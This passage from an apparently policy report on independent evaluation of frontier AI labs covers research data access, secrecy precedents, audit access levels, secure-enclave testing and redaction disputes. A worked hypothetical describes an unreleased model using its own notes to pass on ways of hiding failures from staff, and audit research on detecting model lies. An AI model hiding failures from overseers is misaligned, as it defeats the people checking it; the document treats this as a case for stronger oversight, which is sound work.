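"Systemic risks" include illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. For non-public data, a researcher applies to the Irish regulator, or to the regulator in their own country, which sends the Irish regulator its opinion. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must obey. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that researchers remain under supervision and can lose their access at any time.

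The act also lets a platform object, within 15 days of a request, that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or expose trade secrets. The platform must then propose another way for the researcher to get what the study needs. The regulator decides, so a company that wants to refuse because of spies has to explain the danger to an official who can overrule it. None of the American labs' agreements with evaluators gives an outsider the power to overrule a refusal.

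So far the procedure has produced almost nothing. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official confirmed to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In mid-September there were still no approvals, according to a talk by the German researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

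In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a colleague applied for data to study how paid promotion on TikTok had helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the first day, 28 October 2025, and the Irish regulator refused them on 19 February because they had met only two of seven conditions. Two Dutch universities employed the team, but they failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The Irish regulator also wanted stronger evidence of data security and more justification for the data they requested.

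The researchers do not suggest that TikTok obstructed them. They blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and they defend its strictness because the data could reveal some of Europe's most serious weaknesses. Their experience still shows that a legal right can exclude people almost as effectively as a company can, because a university needs lawyers, security officers and months of time to use it. Regulators had also published little guidance when the first applicants applied.

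Article 40(12) has had more effect. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the decision found that X's charges unlawfully restricted research, and it rejected two of X's reasons for refusing people, that they belonged to no institution and that they lived outside the EU. X had defended the second as data protection. This time the regulator could act against a privacy excuse rather than only complain about it, as in the Ad Observatory dispute four years earlier.

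AI companies are now coming under the same rules. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the act has no category for AI. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Researchers could then request, for instance, internal data on how the chatbot answers questions about elections. They would have a legal claim to such data, whereas testers with ordinary accounts now depend on OpenAI's tolerance or a voluntary safe harbour. But the right applies to the service that Europeans use, so it probably won't cover an unreleased model.

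### British laboratories under attack

British scientists who experimented on animals faced violence for far longer than anyone in the AI industry has. In June 1990, bombs exploded under the cars of a vet and a physiologist within days of each other. Both survived, but the second bomb injured a baby in a pushchair. In 2001, masked attackers beat Brian Cass, the head of the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, with pickaxe handles outside his home. Activists also targeted people with only a distant connection to research. In 2004, they dug up the remains of a woman whose relatives bred guinea pigs for laboratories, and the family gave up the business.

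Many institutions responded by saying as little as possible. Laboratories had good reason to hide names and addresses, because activists chose targets whose details they could find. From 2002, company directors at risk of violence could keep their home addresses off the public register. But institutions also withheld basic facts about which animals they used and why, although this information would hardly have helped anyone carry out an attack.

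The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, a campaign group, asked Newcastle University for details from its licences to experiment on monkeys. The university refused, arguing among other things that releasing the details could endanger its staff. In 2011 an information tribunal largely rejected the university's case and ordered it to release most of the material, without the names of individuals.

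The violence fell after the government brought in new offences in 2005 and the police pursued the organisers. Courts sent four people to prison in 2006 over the guinea-pig farm, and in 2009 jailed seven members of the main campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences for up to 11 years. The laboratories took longer to open up. In October 2012, more than 40 organisations promised greater openness after a government-commissioned poll found that public acceptance of animal research had slipped. The Concordat on Openness on Animal Research followed in May 2014, with 72 signatories.

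Greater safety made openness possible, but the laboratories became more open only when their reputation was at risk. For at least three years after the 2009 sentences, many kept habits of secrecy they had acquired under attack, much as Weber would have predicted. Some people had spoken out before it was safe. The Oxford neuroscientist Colin Blakemore defended his work in public through years of threats, and in 2006 hundreds of students and scientists marched in Oxford to support a new animal laboratory while activists were still attacking the project.

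### What the laboratories now publish

More than 120 universities, companies, charities and other bodies have signed the Concordat. They promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, to talk to the media and the public about it, to give people chances to find out more, and to report on their progress each year. Signatories publish a statement on their websites about their use of animals, and many add the number of animals of each species, photographs and case studies. In 2017, four research institutions, including the University of Oxford, opened their animal rooms to a virtual tour. Oxford had earlier needed a court injunction to keep protesters away from its building site.

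Signatories have reported few bad consequences for their staff, but their reports are collected by Understanding Animal Research, which exists to explain and defend such work, and the institutions most afraid of attack may never have signed. The most dangerous activists were also in prison or had given up by then. The signatories' experience is therefore evidence that laboratories could be more open without bringing the violence back, but not that openness made anyone safer. Some hostility continues. Since 2021 protesters have camped outside a site near Huntingdon that breeds beagles for research, and its owner has gone to court over how the protesters treat staff.

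Public opinion hardly moved. In Ipsos MORI polls in 2014, 2016 and 2018, about two-thirds of people accepted animal research for medical purposes where there was no alternative. Openness evidently didn't cause the backlash some laboratories had feared. It didn't win many people over either, though most of the public has probably never heard of the Concordat.

Campaigners against animal experiments call the Concordat public relations. They are right that each institution chooses its own photographs and examples, and that nobody from outside inspects a laboratory under the Concordat to check whether they are typical. But under a 1986 law, the Home Office, the interior ministry, licenses every site, project and researcher. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced and recommend that it withdraw a licence, though the public can learn only a limited amount from these inspections.

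| Source | What people can learn | Who writes it | Does it name the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordat statements and websites | Species, purposes, often numbers and photographs | The laboratory | Yes |
| Summaries of licensed projects | Aims and expected harm to the animals | The researchers applying for the licence | No |
| National statistics | Procedures by species and severity | The Home Office, from laboratories' returns | No |
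| Inspectors' annual report | Breaches of the rules and the penalties | The Home Office | No |

People who want to know about a particular laboratory must therefore rely on what it writes about itself. Under the same law, officials who reveal information they received in confidence can be imprisoned for up to two years. Parliament passed the law in 1986, when activists were already attacking laboratories, but the confidentiality clause covers commercial secrets and ordinary paperwork as well as people's addresses.

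This arrangement can miss serious problems, as an undercover investigation at Imperial College London showed. In 2013 the same group that had challenged Newcastle published film and notes from an investigator who had worked in Imperial's animal rooms. An inquiry commissioned by Imperial found serious weaknesses in the college's supervision and ethical review. Government inspectors later dismissed most of the specific allegations but confirmed several breaches. Imperial signed the Concordat, which would not have required it to reveal any of this.

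The United States has named laboratories despite similar dangers. In 2008, activists fire-bombed one California scientist's home and another's car, yet the Department of Agriculture kept publishing its inspection reports online with the institutions' names. The department took the reports down in February 2017, citing privacy, and restored them in 2020 after Congress ordered it to. The reports leave out most of the mice and rats used in research, because the inspection law does not cover them, but a neighbour or a journalist can look up what an inspector found at a particular university.

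## How can a lab protect its staff and secrets and still be checked?

Every outsider an AI lab lets in could leak its secrets or lose them to a spy. But most publicly known leaks have come through companies the labs hired for work other than safety checks.

AI companies can lose control of data through their contractors and suppliers. In January 2024, a contractor for Anthropic sent an outside party a file of customers' names and account balances. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which hires people to write and grade training material, kept confidential documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them. That November, hackers took some OpenAI customers' names and e-mail addresses from Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites. The breach at Mercor and Cathedral's intrusion in 2026 also involved suppliers.

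The closest thing to a leak by reviewers happened in November 2024. OpenAI had given artists early access to its video generator, Sora, and some of them put up a web page that let anyone use it. They were protesting that OpenAI wanted unpaid testing and publicity from them. OpenAI suspended access within hours. The artists were not safety reviewers, and they did not release the model's weights or design.

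No publicly known theft of weights or training secrets has been traced to a safety evaluator. The two attacks on METR in the spring of 2026 came closest, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

This clean record is too short to prove much. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Thirty assessments without a leak would be compatible with a 10% chance of a leak in each. In the model of a lab's decision to grant access, the lab refused when the chance of a leak was above 2%, and refusing was also best for society when the chance was above 6%. It would take about 50 assessments without a leak to rule out a risk above 6%, and about 150 to rule out one above 2%. METR's evaluators have had employee-like access to Anthropic only since October 2026, and a careful theft might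 go undetected. Labs therefore have good reason to want controls on evaluators even though no evaluator has leaked.

### What each control costs

Almost every control that stops an evaluator from leaking also gives the lab some power over the evaluator.

| How a secret could get out | Control | Cost to the evaluator's independence | How to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy joins the evaluator's team | Vetting | The lab can reject a critic and call it security | Let a third party do the vetting, and let the evaluator publish the number of refusals |
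| Hackers break into the evaluator's computers | Lab-owned devices | The lab can read notes, drafts and messages | Allow searches only after a suspected leak, with an outsider present |
| Someone copies documents | Supervised reading rooms | The lab sees which documents interest the evaluator and may hold the notes | Supervise documents but not interviews, and leave a sealed copy of the notes with the board |
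| An evaluator takes ideas to a rival | Cooling-off periods | Fewer people can do the work | Apply them only to people who saw designs or training methods |
| Someone copies the model's abilities by asking it thousands of questions | Logged and limited queries | The lab learns the test questions and can guess what the evaluator suspects | Let a third party keep the logs, or hide the questions from the lab |

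Cooling-off periods reduce how many assessments each evaluator can do. Suppose each assessment lasts four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI does, and an evaluator must then wait a year before entering a rival lab. She can start one assessment every 16 months instead of every four, so the field needs four times as many evaluators to do the same work. But a waiting period can also protect independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends one for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, since an auditor who hopes for a job at the lab next month may go easy on it.

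Limits on outgoing data hinder the evaluator much less. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo has suggested that evaluators read models' raw reasoning on machines the developer controls, with a cap on how much data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. At a cap of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take almost three years, while an evaluator's report would go through in a second. The cap does little to protect a training method, which might fit on one page.

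Evaluators can also restrict themselves. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical, and does not let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise material too secret to share. If the lab's own model wrote the summary, the auditors would be relying on the kind of system they were checking.

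### Four levels of assurance

An audit's value depends on how much the auditors had to take on trust. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much that was. Brundage once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | When a lab should reach it |
|---|---|---|
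| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | Now, for frontier AI generally; this matches the best current practice |
| 2 | How risky the company is as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Soon, for the most advanced companies |
| 3 | More than at level 2, taking less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

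METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems and staff seems to move towards level 2. Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models at OpenAI look closer to level 1. If both reported favourably, a reader who knew the levels would give METR's report more weight.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, social harms such as addiction to chatbots, and information security risks, including the theft of models. An auditor who examines a lab's security can find weaknesses before a thief does, and can also test the lab's reasons for secrecy. Suppose a lab refuses to show an evaluator a document, citing the risk of theft. If the auditor finds that 2,000 employees can open the same document without a second check, the lab's explanation is hard to believe.

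They also propose that an audit should state the assumptions behind its conclusions and expire when one of those assumptions stops being true. If a lab retrains its model a week after the audit, the conclusions may not apply to the new version. Auditors would return after major releases and serious incidents, and software would monitor smaller changes.

The higher levels of assurance conflict with secrecy. To rule out deception, auditors would need to see so much that they would become an attractive target for spies. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. These are fair precedents for commercial secrets but weaker ones for weights that the most capable governments may want to steal, since few financial auditors expect such governments to attack them. Several co-authors work for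 organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in the idea, though they also know the work.

### How much access does an audit need?

Labs and evaluators usually argue about how much access evaluators should have to a model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether an auditor can compensate for less access with more questions or more computing power.

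The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only a model's answers. At the next, it also received the probabilities behind them. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between question and answer, starting with the one nearest the answer. The researchers also varied the size of the probe and how many questions the auditor could ask. They then looked for combinations that gave equally accurate audits, which would show whether an auditor could make up for limited access by asking more questions.

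| Task | What they audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small models | More questions and larger probes |
| Detecting whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small models | Deeper access, especially to the model's early layers |
| Detecting lies | Four large language models | The first step into the hidden layers; more questions and larger probes helped modestly |

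A lab that fears revealing its model's design could therefore let a bias auditor ask more questions and use more computing power instead of giving deeper access. It couldn't reasonably offer this to an auditor who suspects it of manipulating the evidence, because that auditor needs the deeper access. For kinds of lies that weren't in the probe's training data, deeper access didn't always help, but larger probes did.

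These results are only a rough guide to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained the probes. A cleverer method might also do better with the same resources. Access to a model's layers also differs from access to documents, logs and staff, which an embedded evaluator may need more.

The researchers use the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach to show other ways a lab can restrict an audit. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Deeper access to another model would not have solved those problems.

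Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Goyal and colleagues offer regulators a way to define it for each kind of audit.

### A test neither side can copy

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a lab sees the test questions, it may train its next model on them, even by accident, and a good score will then be weak evidence of the model's real abilities. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves.

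*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a mutual privacy problem, which arises when the lab wants to hide something the evaluator needs to know and the evaluator also wants to hide something the lab needs to know.

Some of these conflicts have simple solutions. An evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one the lab later sells, but the lab may not want to describe how versions differ. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

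It is harder to hide the test questions from the lab while also hiding the weights from the tester. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports a trial that used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer shouldn't be able to read it. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests maintained by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

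The procedure works as follows:

1. The lab or the evaluator rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects, so neither can secretly substitute a program that copies data.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that works with it.
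4. The lab sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. No code runs until both sides have approved it.
5. The enclave runs the test, the evaluator receives the results, and the machine shuts down.

The fourth step is difficult because the code itself may contain secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding numbers, and nothing that could send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading all of it.

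The trial fell short of this design. According to MINT Research, some of Google's code proved too hard to rewrite with approved operations, so the evaluators accepted code they could not fully inspect. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its own services verified the fingerprint. Using a rival's cloud would give an evaluator more reason for confidence, but Google would have to send its weights there.

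Trask and colleagues cite an estimate that the method added less than 5% to the computing needed. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. The model fitted on one chip, whereas the largest models need many. Still, the trial went well beyond an earlier one in 2024, which used five test questions and GPT-2, an old model anyone could download.

The trial showed that a lab and an evaluator can largely protect their secrets from each other. But AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned nothing about whether the model was safe. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, which developed the software, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

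Enclaves work well for tests made up of questions and answers. A government could use one to test a model's hacking skills without revealing classified questions. But an enclave can't be used to interview an engineer or find out that managers ignored a warning.

### Who reads the full report?

An evaluator can give different readers different versions of the same report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Competitors then don't see the redacted facts, but some of the people who could act on them do.

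More than 100 researchers and others set out similar conditions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to be able to talk to a lab's board promptly, without managers filtering what they say, and to be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if a finding is unflattering. Labs could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would have limited time to do it.

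The lab's review needs a deadline because delaying a report can be as effective as redacting it. If a lab takes three months to review a report on a model but releases the model after one month, readers get the warning too late.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles for reporting evaluations. According to a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), evaluators should clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold details such as data on chemical weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. This protects the public from attackers while letting other scientists judge whether the test made sense.

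"Intellectual property" is the broadest of the letter's exceptions and the easiest to abuse, since a lab can claim that almost any fact about an unreleased model qualifies. Evaluators with meta-transparency can tell readers that they disagree with a redaction, but they can't reverse it, and neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI board committee that hears Transluce's disputes is neutral.

A neutral judge could settle disputes over what an evaluator may publish. The lab and the evaluator would choose the judge in advance, or ask a court or professional body to appoint one. The lab would have to explain by a set deadline what harm publication would do and why vaguer wording wouldn't prevent it. If it missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish. The judge's decision would bind both sides, and the evaluator would keep its right to publish even if the lab ended the visit.

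The US government has something similar for classified documents. Since the 1990s, people who fail to get a document declassified have been able to appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has released at least part of the material in most of the cases it has decided. This suggests that agencies often withhold more than they need to. The panel's members come from the agencies that keep such secrets, so even reviewers with some sympathy for secrecy can get material released.

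A judge is one more person who could leak, but a vetted judge who reads a few disputed paragraphs in the lab's office adds little risk compared with the risk from employees who already know the secret. For most disputes, the judge would also need to understand both AI and security.

### One finding, from discovery to publication

Suppose evaluators embedded at a lab are testing an unreleased model that writes notes to itself between tasks. A secret training method lets the model compress these notes, which makes it much cheaper to run. In 12 of 400 tests, the evaluators find the model using its notes to pass on ways of hiding failures from staff. A version trained without the method does this in 1 of 400 tests.

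The evaluators tell the lab's safety team and a board committee what they found the same day, because the lab may need to stop using the model before anyone has agreed on a public report. They repeat the tests, write a draft on the lab's computers, and leave a sealed copy of their notes with the committee. The lab then has ten days to request redactions. It asks for four, and the evaluators dispute two.

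| Passage | Why the lab wants it removed | Evaluators' answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the method compresses notes | Competitors could copy it | Agree | Withheld for a year, then reviewed |
| The questions that trigger the behaviour | Attackers could reuse them | Agree | Withheld from the public |
| The role of the new training method | Competitors would start looking for it | Readers need to know that training caused the problem | The judge allows "a recent change in training" |
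| The figures of 12 in 400 and 1 in 400 | They reveal how well the model works | They reveal nothing about its design | The judge allows publication |

The board and the regulator receive all four passages. The public can read that an unreleased model passed itself ways to hide failures in 12 of 400 tests, up from 1 of 400 before a recent change in training. The report says that the lab removed two passages and that the evaluators consider both removals justified.

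Readers need to know the number of tests, which is easy to overlook. If the lab had let the evaluators publish only "3%", readers couldn't have known whether the evaluators saw the behaviour in 12 of 400 tests or in 1 of 33, and a single case might be a fluke. The report leaves out the name of the engineer who first showed the evaluators the strange notes, because readers don't need it to judge the danger.

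Competitors might still guess from the published version that the lab has changed how its model keeps notes, and the smartest might work out how. A lab that refuses to publish even this version is asking the public to accept a risk it won't describe, and the judge would need a strong reason to agree.

### Protecting staff without watching critics

Staff names and addresses are the easiest information to protect, because outsiders rarely need them to check a lab. Without hiding any safety tests, a lab can remove staff directories from its website, identify junior researchers by role in public documents, and help employees get their home addresses taken down. Starting in August 2026, California's Delete Act requires companies that sell personal data to process deletion requests made through a single state website.

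Some people have to stay identifiable. The public should know which executive approved a model's release, though not where that executive lives. Evaluators also need to disclose conflicts of interest. If naming an evaluator would endanger them, their organisation could disclose the conflict publicly and give the name only to the board and the neutral judge.

Security teams also have to decide whom to worry about. In research for the Secret Service published in the late 1990s, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent figures in the United States. They found no useful profile of an attacker, and fewer than a tenth of the people had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Actions such as finding out a target's movements or getting a weapon were more revealing. Most of the people in the study had an interest in politics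 or fame, so it may be less informative about an employee with a grudge.

Screening people by their opinions would also flag mostly harmless people, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people post angry messages about a lab and five of them will try to attack it. A screening method that catches four of the five and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag about 1,004 people. The security team would then have collected information on about 1,000 harmless critics to find four attackers.

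A lab could instead open a file on someone only after they have done something specific, such as threatening a person, following an employee home, trying to get into a building or asking where an executive will be. Attending a lawful protest or calling for a ban on AI wouldn't count. Each file would expire after a fixed period unless the person did something like this again, and an independent reviewer would check a sample of the files. The rule would still cover the man who followed an employee into Anthropic's headquarters. A lab using it would probably have missed Moreno-Gama before he acted, but the moderators who could read his messages missed him too.

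Staff also need someone to turn to outside management. An engineer whose family a foreign government has threatened may be afraid to tell an insider-risk team that can end her career. A researcher who has seen managers ignore a danger has a similar problem. Both could write to a board committee or an outside ombudsman whose messages the security team can't read. Ideally they would use a personal phone, since company computers may record everything. The engineer would also need a promise that she won't automatically lose her job for reporting the pressure, because otherwise she would have a strong reason to hide it.

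American aviation has used this approach since 1976. Pilots and other workers can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA can't punish pilots, so they have less to fear from telling the truth. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. The protection excludes crimes and accidents, and an AI lab would need similar limits so that a thief couldn't escape punishment by confessing first.

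### What new laws would require

Voluntary arrangements last only as long as the lab wants them to. The main proposal in Congress to change this is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports, risk management plans and continuing assessments, all depending on the developer's size.

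The FRONTIER Act came from a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That 269-page bill would have required audits of the leading labs twice a year but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

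OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large company may welcome a rule that its competitors must also follow, so OpenAI might support the law whether it is strong or weak. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and doesn't require labs to record decisions at the time they make them. If a lab reconstructs its reasons for a decision a year later, an auditor can't tell what managers knew when they made it.

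None of this is law yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (CyberScoop, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

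Illinois has gone further. MINT Research reports that SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The audits will check whether companies comply with the law, which is narrower than checking whether their models are safe. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want national standards to prevent differing state rules, so a federal law could replace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

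A law can give auditors access to labs and also reduce the risk of leaks. Bank examiners, for example, commit a federal crime if they reveal borrowers' names without permission. Similar penalties for AI auditors would give labs one less reason to demand contractual control over what auditors write, provided the law exempted protected whistleblower disclosures.

Auditors' pay also needs a rule. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no money for the Gemini trial, and Brundage has suggested that companies could in future pay auditors without choosing them. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised the accountants of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors who go easy on a client, whereas a lab would not penalise them for that in its own contract.

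### Would a government evaluator be better?

A government body can check a lab without depending on it for money. Its staff can get security clearances and use classified knowledge of weapons or hacking in their tests. A law could give them the right to enter the lab, like the right resident inspectors have at nuclear plants. But the body depends on politicians, who may have their own reasons to hide a bad result.

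The American body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had already renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

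By then the center was in trouble. A new director had lost the job within days in April, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, as The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

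It has also stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, said officials had ordered a pause in public reports while the administration carried out an executive order on AI. That explanation does not involve spies or violence. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

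In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who would not be named. The two reports describe slightly different arrangements but support each other, and The Information's sources included a White House official.

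Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. Nobody has shown that an official changed a result, but without public reports, outsiders would have trouble detecting it. A lab could also cite a favourable government test that nobody else can read.

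Britain's institute has more money and still publishes, but it too can test models largely because the labs let it. Governments also buy AI systems for their armies and intelligence services, so a government evaluator may be assessing a product that another department wants to use.

Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each test by a fixed date, with the same narrow security exceptions that would apply to a private evaluator. It could also give the director a fixed term, although this is a limited protection. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, and President Trump still dismissed one in June 2025.

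Private and government evaluators have different weaknesses, so both could reasonably check the same lab. A lab can stop inviting METR, but it can't turn away a government inspector who has a legal right of entry. The White House can tell CAISI to stop publishing, but it has no such authority over METR. If both evaluators had seen the same evidence, an unwelcome finding would be much harder to suppress, because the lab and the government would both have to want it hidden.
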